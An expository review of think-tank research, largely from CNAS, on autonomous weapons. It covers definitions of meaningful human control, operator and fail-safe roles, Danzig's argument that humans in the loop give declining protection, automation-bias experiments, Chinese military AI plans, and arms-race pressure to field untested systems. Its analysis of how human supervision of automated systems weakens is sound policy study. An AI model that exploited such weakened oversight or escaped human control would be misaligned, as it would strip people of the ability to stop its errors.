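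Brian Hall, who analysed autonomy programmes for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, accepted much of the 2016 analysis in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017). He agreed that complexity raises the risk of failure and that an enemy might take over a weapon through its software. But he expected the military's existing weapon safety reviews to manage the danger with minor changes, supported by more simulation and testing. Those reviews require someone to judge whether a risk is acceptable before full development begins, when the only figures available are estimates of the kind that differed a thousandfold at NASA.

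## What human control can and cannot do: the work of 2015 to 2018

If testing cannot find every fault in a weapon, the harm from a fault depends on the people who can stop the weapon. CNAS authors disagreed about how much those people can achieve. In 2015 Horowitz and Scharre tried to define human control, and in 2016 Scharre proposed dividing the work between people and machines. In a 2018 CNAS report, Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, argued that keeping a human in the loop helps very little.

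### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, a few months after Directive 3000.09 appeared. By May 2014 the phrase was a main theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Many supporters of a ban wanted to require such control for all weapons, expecting that autonomous weapons would not meet the requirement. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that the phrase might be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" unless it was defined.

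Horowitz and Scharre began with what the word "meaningful" rules out. If a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but without knowing at what or why. A soldier with a sword is at the other extreme, and most modern fighting lies somewhere in between. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, learns everything about the target from sensors and computers, and leaves the steering to the missile. They counted this as meaningful control because the pilot understands the weapon and judges whether the shot is lawful.

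They drew three elements of human control from cases like these. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, good design, testing and training give them effective control of the weapon. The first two elements keep someone legally and morally responsible for an attack. The third addresses weapons that are lawful when they work but dangerous when they malfunction.

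Some advocates of a ban wanted a much stricter standard. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and the means to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers had fought without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. If hardly any weapon in history had met ICRAC's standard, the standard could not identify what was new about autonomy. They preferred Article 36's version, which required "adequate" information, a positive action by a human to start the attack, and accountability for the result.

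Definitions also differed on what the human must control. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defined the phrase as control over the selection and engagement of targets. Autonomous weapons do both without a human, so requiring such control comes close to banning them. Horowitz and Scharre asked for control over the *use* of a weapon. A commander who understood the Harpy munition and knew what was in its search area could arguably meet that standard just by launching it. They left open whether control should apply to the rules of engagement, the order to attack or the single shot. Article 36 wanted human control over each attack, though one attack could include several targets.

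Horowitz and Scharre based their standard on existing practice because, they argued, governments would not adopt a definition that outlawed weapons already used without controversy. This is sound political advice, but a standard based on existing practice cannot show that the practice is wrong. Their first two elements also add little to the laws of war, which already require commanders to judge whether an attack is lawful. In a statement to the UN talks that April, CNAS (2015) presented the elements as a description of how people control non-autonomous weapons and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept. States later agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the consensus ends there, and that even supporters of meaningful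 human control disagree about what it requires.

The US government kept its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which was older than "meaningful human control". The American wording probably suited Washington because it leaves room for ships' automatic missile defences and many ordinary missiles, which ICRAC's idea of control would have put in doubt. It was also departmental policy, which the Pentagon could rewrite, whereas some advocates wanted meaningful human control to become a new principle of the laws of war. In substance, the American standard was fairly close to the CNAS definition. Horowitz and Scharre listed the directive's rules on testing, training and clear controls among the ways to keep a weapon controllable.

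### The operator, the moral agent and the fail-safe

In the 2016 report on operational risk, Scharre asked what makes human control effective, rather than what makes it meaningful. He proposed "centaur warfighting", in which machines would do what they do better and people would do the rest. The Pentagon was pursuing a similar idea under Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, the former CNAS chief executive. Scharre noted in the preface to Hawley's report on the Patriot that collaboration between humans and machines was central to Work's "third offset strategy". Given Work's career, CNAS and the Pentagon probably exchanged ideas on the subject, but the overlap doesn't establish who took the idea from whom.

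Scharre distinguished three roles that people play when a weapon attacks. The essential operator does something the weapon needs to hit its target. The moral agent judges whether the attack is worth the harm it may do. The fail-safe watches for trouble and can change or stop the attack.

He illustrated all three with an incident from NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. On April 17, 1999, two American F-15Es set out to destroy a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. One of them launched an AGM-130, which an officer in the aircraft steers using the picture from an infrared sensor in the weapon's nose. The crew had coordinates but could not find the radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer said, "I'm ditching in this field," and steered the weapon into open ground several hundred metres away. Nobody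 on the crew's side who reviewed the tape could identify a radar, but they could clearly see the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church.

That officer did all three jobs at once, but engineers can separate them. A GPS-guided bomb steers itself, so it needs no essential operator after launch. If it has a radio link and the crew can see the target area, the crew can still call off the strike. In a hospital, a machine may keep a patient alive while people decide whether it should continue. Airline pilots now serve largely as fail-safes for the autopilot. Scharre expected machines to take over the operator's job in many weapons and often to do it better, but he thought the other two jobs would be far harder to automate.

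Scharre's model for the future was the counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM), which was already defending American bases from incoming fire. Its radars detect and track each round, and its software marks a no-fire sector around every friendly aircraft. In theory it could run without an operator, but one must confirm that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before it fires. The army designed C-RAM after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and Scharre found it understandable that the army wanted both safeguards.

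Scharre compared the operator to a circuit breaker in a stock market, because the pause before each shot loosens the coupling between one event and the next. But a C-RAM operator he quoted said the human "just presses the button" that authorises the system to fire, which is uncomfortably close to the person in the room with the light. Whether C-RAM's operator is any better depends on how carefully he or she checks, and Scharre conceded that without the right training and culture the human would be in the loop "in name only".

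Scharre illustrated the value of human judgment with the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Petrov was on duty on September 26, 1983, when a new Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He was supposed to report any attack to his superiors, but he reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction instead. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Scharre wrote that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

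Petrov could correct the computer, even though he had no better view of the American missile fields, because he knew how a nuclear war would probably start and the computer's program did not include that knowledge. The case shows that people can catch a machine's error in this way, but not that they usually will. Another officer might have followed the procedure, and Scharre acknowledged that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a report of an attack. Petrov was also a good fail-safe because he departed from doctrine, which armed forces seldom encourage.

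### When a vehicle loses contact

A human can approve or stop an attack only if the weapon can communicate. Radio works badly under water, and an enemy will try to jam it anywhere. Scharre therefore set out three rules that a military could give an uninhabited vehicle for when it is out of contact.

| Rule | Attack targets a human has already approved | Use lethal force in self-defence | Attack new targets it finds |
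|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | No, only jamming or other non-lethal means | No |
| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Yes, within limits | No |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the 2012 directive, a vehicle could go through ordinary approval only if it followed the fail-safe rule. A vehicle that fired in its own defence while out of contact would have needed the senior review, because nobody was on board or supervising it.

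Scharre thought the fail-dangerous rule might be warranted, because without it an enemy could jam a vehicle and then destroy it unopposed. But the rule depends on the vehicle correctly detecting an attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were defending themselves, and a vehicle following the rule could make the same mistake with nobody there to question it.

Scharre saw much less need for the fail-deadly rule. One possible argument for it is that hackers cannot exploit a radio link if the weapon has none. Scharre called this "a strange choice", because malicious software can still get in during maintenance, such as on a USB stick, and the owners would have given up their means of regaining control of the weapon. He was even more doubtful about autonomous weapons that target people. Soldiers on foot approach so slowly, compared with missiles, that a defender loses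 almost nothing by waiting for a human to approve each shot.

### Danzig's objection

Two years later, CNAS published Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (May 30, 2018), which took a much bleaker view of the human in the loop. It dealt with synthetic biology and computer networks as well as AI. Scharre hosted the CNAS event that launched it. Danzig later took the argument to the University of Oxford, which listed it in a seminar series of the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group concerned with the political effects of advanced AI.

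American strategy aims at technological superiority over every potential opponent. Danzig accepted the reasons for this, but argued that superiority is not the same as security. Nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks had all brought surprises, and he expected the same from new technologies that are complex, opaque and constantly interacting. He predicted accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when systems interact. He concluded that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions. This is loss of control in the broad CNAS sense, which includes a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory as well as a program that malfunctions.

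Deterrence of attacks, the usual defence of superiority, "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence", in Danzig's words. It works by frightening people who are thinking of doing harm, so it does not prevent coding errors.

Superiority also doesn't last, because other countries copy or steal new technology soon after it appears. Danzig expected many of them to have lower safety standards and to spend less on meeting them. As the number of systems grows, the number of possible interactions grows faster. Ten systems can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. The American pursuit of superiority could therefore make Americans less safe, since an engineered germ or computer virus released by accident abroad can spread to the United States. Danzig thought nobody could reliably estimate these risks, and he saw no way to eliminate them or even stop them from growing.

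He considered the standard reassurance, a human in the loop, to be "of little and declining benefit". In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, he said that designers cannot rely on the human "as much as we'd like to think". According to the article, most pilots, ship's captains and missile crews no longer see the enemy. They see a screen showing what computers have put together from radar, sonar and satellite data. A person who knows only what the machine supplies cannot independently check it. If the software mistakes builders carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers, or traces a cyber attack to the wrong country, the human who decides whether to shoot or retaliate starts from that mistake.

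People also find it hard to respond well in an emergency after long periods with little to do. After the Patriot shootdowns, Army general Michael Vane described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic", as quoted by Breaking Defense. Airline pilots, whom Scharre had cited as fail-safes, have the same difficulty. On Air France flight 447, a minor sensor fault made the autopilot disconnect. The junior pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

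Danzig also applied the point to governments. In 1914 the great powers had plans for mobilising huge armies by railway and telegraph, and each feared that the other side would be ready first. When the German emperor asked whether he could fight Russia but not France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. Humans were in the loop at every stage, but the system they had built left them almost no choices. The example extends the argument well beyond misleading computers and poor displays, since neither caused the emperor's problem.

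As a first remedy, Danzig wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to design systems from the outset to fail less harmfully and recover more easily, because the insecurity of computer networks shows how hard it is to fix a technology once everyone depends on it. He suggested built-in off switches, such as the one that shut down Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, after a certain time. He also wanted "red teams" of outsiders to look for possible errors. His report reprints a list of questions that Jason Matheny, then the director of the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, used before starting new programmes. The questions include how long a rival would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret having developed it if it leaked.

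Danzig argued that because some failures will happen anyway, the military should shift some of the effort it devotes to hostile acts to planning for accidents. He said it should also help opponents keep control of their own systems, through shared reporting, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties. He called this cooperation the most demanding of his proposals, but told Breaking Defense that nuclear arms control, though laborious and imperfect, had made the world safer. Many experts in the 1960s had expected dozens of nuclear powers, but there were nine in 2018. Arms control deserves only part of the credit, and a treaty on software would be harder to verify than one on missiles.

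### Chess and the value of a human partner

Scharre and Danzig disagree most directly about whether a human adds anything to a capable machine. Scharre argued that one does, partly using evidence from chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. The computer prevented blunders while the human managed strategy and chose between different programs' suggestions. Scharre wrote in 2016 that such teams played better than any person or program alone.

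Scharre qualified this in a footnote, writing that humans added nothing and might do harm when they had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. He expected that limit to lengthen until humans were no use however long they had. He cited a 2013 blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, who had already suggested in its title that the turning point might be near. The analogy no longer holds, because chess programs are now so far ahead of people that a human partner who overrules one is much more likely to spoil a move than to improve it.

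The same thing can happen to a human who checks targets. Suppose a machine chooses wrongly in 10 of 1,000 engagements, and its supervisor catches half of those errors but also refuses 2 per cent of the correct shots. The supervisor prevents five wrong attacks and blocks about 20 right ones. If a better machine makes only one error in 1,000, the supervisor prevents an average of 0.5 wrong attacks and still blocks about 20 right ones. Whether the supervisor is worth having then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. People on the base may die if the supervisor blocks a shot at a mortar round, and an airliner may be shot down if the supervisor allows a wrong one.

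Chess is a poor guide to the fail-safe role, though. Its rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board, so it has no equivalent of a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds. Kasparov's partner was also there to find better moves, whereas the C-RAM operator is there to stop the system from repeating a bad engagement. A person who is useless at the first task can still be worth having for the second if they notice when something has gone wrong.

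### Experiments on automation bias

People are less likely to notice an AI system's errors when automation bias is strong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warned that the bias erodes users' ability to control a system meaningfully. Horowitz, who helped define meaningful human control in 2015, later measured the bias.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The samples were representative of all adults except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants judged by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft sometimes hidden. They gave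 an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and participants learned that this adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong, and in a control condition they gave none.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. These results support training, but they also suggest that a short course may be worse than none. The result for the group with the most background needs some caution, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. A "high" background therefore mostly meant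 that people reported experience and familiarity with AI.

The participants were ordinary adults, most of whom will never have to identify an aircraft. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin therefore gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often. The rates are 14 and 23 per cent in the paper's summary tables and 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text, but the ratio is similar. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made little difference to the cadets, but they were nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing.

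Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their training, though they say they cannot prove the cause. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the cadets were better at the task, and so had less reason to take advice. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The cadets' preference for well-tested advisers would be sensible in real life, but it did not make them more accurate in the experiment, because those advisers were wrong as often as the others. The two surveys were also done in different years, 2022 and 2025, and public experience of AI changed a great deal in between.

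Other research is less encouraging. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. These findings help explain Danzig's word "declining". As a machine improves, its supervisors see fewer errors, trust it more and check it less, so they are less prepared for its rare serious errors.

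*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American AI policy group ARI, goes further and argues that supervision "on the loop" becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. The experiments do not establish that. Most participants kept their own answer most of the time, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result. But the experiments also left out fear, fatigue and an enemy trying to deceive the operator, all of which could make the bias worse in war.

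### Where a human in the loop helps

The evidence supports Danzig's view that a human is a weak and weakening defence against a machine's first error. *Technology Roulette* goes too far in extending this to human control in general. If nobody can reliably estimate the risks of these technologies, as Danzig held, it is hard to know that a human operator reduces them only a little. Scharre's circuit breaker can also work even if the operator fails to prevent the first error, provided they notice it in time to refuse the next shot.

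That protection is only available when a failure happens in small steps that someone can see. It works for a gun or a missile battery, but it would do nothing about an escaped pathogen or a nuclear attack launched on a false warning, where the first error may be the only one that matters. Danzig had such dangers in mind as well as weapons, which explains some of the difference between the two men's views. For those dangers, his advice to build safeguards into the design is clearly better than relying on an operator. It is good advice for ordinary weapons too, if *Machine Failing* is right about the causes of the Patriot accidents.

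Designers can also make the operator more useful by providing information that does not pass through the same software, making it as easy to refuse as to approve, and quickly reporting what each shot hit. Petrov had only his general knowledge to check the computer against. The officer over Serbia had a live picture of the target and could steer the weapon elsewhere. An operator who sees only a symbol on a screen and a request for approval has less to work with than either of them.

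Recent American use of AI in targeting may make it harder for people to act as a circuit breaker. According to Kahn and colleagues, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which finds and sorts possible targets with AI, to do with 20 people the work that had required more than 2,000 in a targeting cell during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information within minutes for decisions that once took hours or days. People still make the final decisions, so this is not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definitions. But far fewer people are there to question what the software proposes, and they may not get the feedback that a circuit breaker needs. The Patriot crews found out quickly that they had shot down friendly aircraft, but a targeting staff may not learn for weeks, if ever, that it chose the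 wrong building, and until then it has no reason to refuse the software's next proposal.

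## Arms races and pressure to skimp on safety: the work of 2017 to 2021

Until 2017, CNAS authors writing about the dangers of military AI mostly asked how a weapon might fail and whether its crew could stop it. That July, the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). It also listed military uses, including war-gaming and support for commanders' decisions. CNAS authors then wrote much more about rivalry, and about how the fear of falling behind might make militaries less cautious.

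CNAS had already written about rivals in 2014, when Work and Brimley warned that cheap robotics would spread to America's opponents. But the Chinese plan set a goal and a date, and CNAS responded quickly. It published a long study of Chinese military thinking in November 2017. In March 2018 it launched a task force on AI and national security, co-chaired by Robert Work, who had by then left the Pentagon (CNAS 2018).

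### What Chinese officers were writing

Elsa Kania, an adjunct fellow at CNAS, based *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017) on Chinese government plans, press reports, patents and articles by officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. PLA writers expected today's "informatized" warfare to give way to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would be as important as information technology is now. The PLA had been slow to adopt information technology, and its strategists feared that another "generational gap" would open between the PLA and the American military.

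The game of go influenced PLA strategists more than any war did. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and the PLA held high-level seminars on the result. Influential strategists concluded that a machine could do the kind of planning that command in war requires. Their analogy between go and war has the same weakness as Scharre's analogy with chess.

The "singularity" of Kania's title is the point at which combat moves too fast for the human mind to follow. Some PLA thinkers expected commanders to keep final authority then but stop taking part in individual decisions, which would put them on the loop instead of in it. Kania thought the PLA might be more willing than the US military to take people out of the loop altogether, but her evidence was mixed. PLA commanders centralise decisions and tend to distrust their subordinates, so they might prefer machines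 to junior officers, or they might be just as unwilling to delegate to a machine. She found no official PLA strategy for AI and called her analysis "somewhat speculative".

Kania warned that this competition could make crises harder to control. Algorithms trained on different data in different countries might interact unexpectedly, and a conflict could escalate under its own momentum as each side felt pressure to decide faster than the other. She advised the Pentagon to study these risks, set up formal procedures for testing AI, and support unofficial or semi-official talks with China.

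Articles by officers show what they think, but little about what Chinese weapons can do. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, still found the sophistication of those weapons difficult to evaluate. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a survey of 52 articles published between late 2017 and 2020, supports her account of the officers' ideas. It describes the same expectation that AI and autonomy will dominate the battlefield.

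### What Chinese officials told Gregory Allen

Allen, who later corrected the common misreading of Directive 3000.09, went to China four times in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and company executives. He described what he learned in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). Many of the people he met shared Scharre and Kania's worries. One official feared that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", because a state that risks only machines may be readier to attack. Others expected more misunderstandings and unintended escalation, since no agreed norms covered the new systems. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank supported something like arms control for military robots and for AI in cyber security, but thought it would be unusually difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

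China was also pursuing military AI as fast as it could. Zeng Yi, an executive at one of its largest defence companies, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025 and that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields. China's defence ministry had set up two research centres for AI and unmanned systems, with more than 200 staff between them. A Chinese manufacturer, Ziyan, had sold the United Arab Emirates a small armed helicopter drone that it advertised as capable of autonomous precision strikes.

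Allen did not conclude that the officials were lying, because states have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. He thought the best evidence of insincerity was China's position at the United Nations in April 2018, when it supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have affected almost nothing. Private remarks to a visiting American are weak evidence of sincerity, since the speaker risks little by making them. A September 2018 white paper, in which an influential Chinese government think tank urged its own government to avoid an AI arms race, is better evidence.

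### The spending test

Whether an arms race had already begun depends on the definition. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) used one that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. It defines an arms race as two or more states of roughly comparable strength, whose defence policies depend heavily on each other, increasing their military spending at abnormal rates because of their rivalry. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race its growth exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25.

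Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on strength and rivalry, but argued that they did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7 per cent of a total of more than $700 billion.

The conclusion is right by Wallace's definition, but the test is too coarse to detect a race in a single technology. If the rest of the Pentagon's budget grew by a normal 5 per cent, AI spending would have to rise from $5 billion to about $40 billion in one year before total growth reached 10 per cent. The 0.7 per cent figure is also a share of one year's budget, while Wallace's test concerns growth. It covers only the United States, because China does not publish complete figures for its AI spending.

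Scharre's other objection was that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon. Horowitz had developed the comparison to electricity in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Countries may well be racing to adopt AI throughout their economies, but most of the money comes from private companies that do not make weapons. Scharre expected the greatest long-term advantages to come from higher productivity, as they did in the industrial revolution. Europe made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 and 62 per cent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land.

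### A competition in speed

Scharre thought "security dilemma" was a better name for the rivalry. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the term for situations in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Meserole (2018) had already applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*. Rivals in a security dilemma may spend a great deal and end up no safer. They may also change war for the worse. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly out of fear of French work on poison gas, and the weapons increased suffering on both sides while giving neither much military advantage.

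AI could have a similar effect by speeding up war. In 2016 Work, then deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' fully automated weapons made decisions, "even if they're bad", faster than American teams of people and machines. One state automates to gain time and its rival does the same to keep up, so neither gains a lasting lead. If this continues, armed forces may act faster than their leaders can follow, and leaders may be unable to stop the fighting when they want to. Scharre cited the Chinese idea of a battlefield singularity and a similar American one, "hyperwar". Amir Husain, who helped coin the American term, was a member of the CNAS task force.

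This adds a motive to the "flash war" of the 2016 risk analysis, and so explains why governments might remove the human pause even if they understand its value. But the motive is much stronger in some kinds of fighting than in others. A ship under missile attack gains a great deal from reacting in seconds, but a defender facing soldiers on foot, as Scharre had noted, gains almost nothing. Automation might therefore stay limited to missile defence and a few similar tasks.

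### Fielding systems before they are safe

Competition could also shorten the time between inventing a system and using it. Scharre made this argument for a wide audience in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), writing that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that it would fall behind. He imagined a government with an AI tool that could break into enemy networks undetected. The government might cut testing short if it suspected that a rival was close to having the same tool, even if the rival was nowhere near.

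His main example of a military cutting tests is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Four crashed during development, killing 30 service members. The programme had planned 103 tests of a condition called vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own turbulent air and loses lift. Under schedule pressure, it carried out only 33. In April 2000 an Osprey entered that condition and crashed, killing 19 people.

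The Osprey shows that a military will skip tests to save time, but the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Scharre takes his examples of competition leading to accidents from business, citing self-driving cars and airliner autopilots. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) offers more recent support, arguing that the American military's hurry to adopt large general-purpose AI models is leading to a "race to the bottom". But it puts much of the blame on AI developers for replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own.

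Armed forces also accept accidents as part of their work. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly 32 per cent of all deaths in the forces. Slow bureaucracy doesn't prevent haste. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how rivalry can lead two careful militaries to field unsafe systems. Militaries A and B have similar AI systems, and each chooses either full testing or early fielding. If only one fields early, it gains 4 points and the other loses 4. If both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage. A military that fields early also loses 3 points because of accidents.

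| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: +1 |
| **A fields early** | A: +1, B: −4 | A: −3, B: −3 |

If B tests fully, A gets 0 points by testing and 1 by fielding early. If B fields early, A loses 4 points by testing and only 3 by fielding early. Fielding early is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both field early and lose 3 points each, although they would have got 0 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

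The result assumes that speed brings an advantage and that a military loses less from its own system's accidents than from delay. If accidents take away 5 points instead of 3, a military that fields early gets −1 against a rival that tests and −5 against one that doesn't. It would get 0 and −4 by testing, so both sides test. The dilemma also disappears if an untested system works too badly to give its owner any advantage. This is why Scharre told the Pentagon that rigorous testing would make its AI more effective as well as safer.

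Harm to others makes the outcome worse without changing anyone's choice. Suppose each system fielded early also takes 1 point from the other side, perhaps because it fires on that side's forces by mistake. Neither military can avoid this loss by changing its own decision, so both still field early, and each now loses 4 points. Danzig had made a similar point in *Technology Roulette* about accidents that spread across borders.

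The temptation to skimp on safety probably varies a great deal between peace and war. A peacetime military that delays a system by a year may lose very little, while an accident can end the programme. In war the same delay could lose it a battle, and Scharre expected the pressure to be worst then. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) noted that scholars had long known that competition encourages risk-taking, but had not adequately studied when the effect is strong or weak. It asked how the strength of the effect depends on the trade-off between safety and performance, and on who is ahead. The example here assumes two equal militaries, so it leaves out the question of who is ahead.

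### The advice to lead

While Scharre was warning about races, CNAS was also advising the United States on how to stay ahead. In CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Horowitz, Kania, Allen and Scharre expected leadership in AI to be critical to the future balance of power, and regretted that the United States, unlike China, had no structured national strategy. They also warned, in one paragraph, that countries that saw large advantages in being first might put safety aside.

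CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019) made 25 recommendations for American leadership in AI. It called on the federal government to spend $25 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025, about five times the roughly $5 billion planned for 2020, and to admit more skilled immigrants. It also recommended working with allies to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, to slow China's efforts to produce its own chips. Work's foreword called for a national response like the one to the space race. At the launch, according to CNAS's transcript, Scharre welcomed the report as a blueprint for maintaining American leadership.

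The two kinds of advice are logically compatible. A country can have the best researchers and the most chips and still test every weapon fully. Scharre wrote in 2021 that the main risk was that a military would take shortcuts on safety to finish sooner, not that it would begin adopting AI early. A lead could even help, since a military that is comfortably ahead loses less by waiting for its test results.

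In practice they conflict more than CNAS authors acknowledged. A lead that makes delay less risky for the United States makes it riskier for China, and export controls are meant to preserve that lead. In the example, these controls may increase what B stands to lose by testing fully while A moves ahead. Chinese planners can also see American budgets and export rules much more easily than American test records, so they have more evidence of American ambition than of American caution.

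*The American AI Century* mentions that competition can tempt countries to take shortcuts on safety and asks the government to work with safety researchers. But none of its 25 headline recommendations is about testing military systems before use. The closest is a proposed government subcommittee on AI standards and measurement. Officials who followed only the headline recommendations would have pursued AI leadership with few of the safeguards Scharre thought necessary. Scharre later told TIME that worrying about AI accidents was a minority view in national security circles, which tend to put staying ahead of competitors first.

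### Does talk of a race cause one?

By 2019 the phrase "AI arms race" was common in American politics. When Kania's report came out, The Next Web's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017) presented it as news from "the AI arms race", and BBC's *World power 'threatened' by Chinese AI* (2017) quoted an expert who suspected "sabre-rattling". Kania herself questioned the label in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018). In late 2019 the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a televised debate that the United States was in danger of losing the race to China, and Foreign Policy (2019) used his claim to introduce a critique of the idea.

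Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, had argued against such language in 2018, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages governments to cut corners and makes cooperation harder. Heather Roff objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the phrase "misrepresents the competition going on among countries".

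Scharre largely agreed. *Killer Apps* said that talk of an arms race could easily become self-fulfilling, and criticised a senior Pentagon official who had spoken of one in 2018 without mentioning the risks. The 2021 article quotes Roff with approval and advises governments to avoid the phrase. Yet the subtitle of *Killer Apps* was "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race", and the 2021 article describes an "arms race in speed", borrowing the term from biologists who study predators and prey.

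The usual reply to the critics is that the rivalry is real and that different words would not end it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, told the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it" in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. Scharre still held up the report as a model, because another chapter dealt with the risks of AI in war and called for better testing. Kania's evidence also gives the reply some support, since the PLA writers she studied were reacting to AlphaGo and the Pentagon's technology programmes, which would have alarmed them whatever Americans called the competition.

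The effect of arms-race language depends on what each side stands to gain. In the worked example, fielding early is the better choice whatever the rival does, so gentler language would change nothing. But if being first is worth only 2 points, while being left behind still loses 4 and accidents lose 3, a military does best by testing if its rival tests (0 instead of −1) and by fielding early if its rival fields early (−3 instead of −4). It will therefore field early if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. A speech about an arms race could then change its decision, and so could credible evidence that the other side is testing properly.

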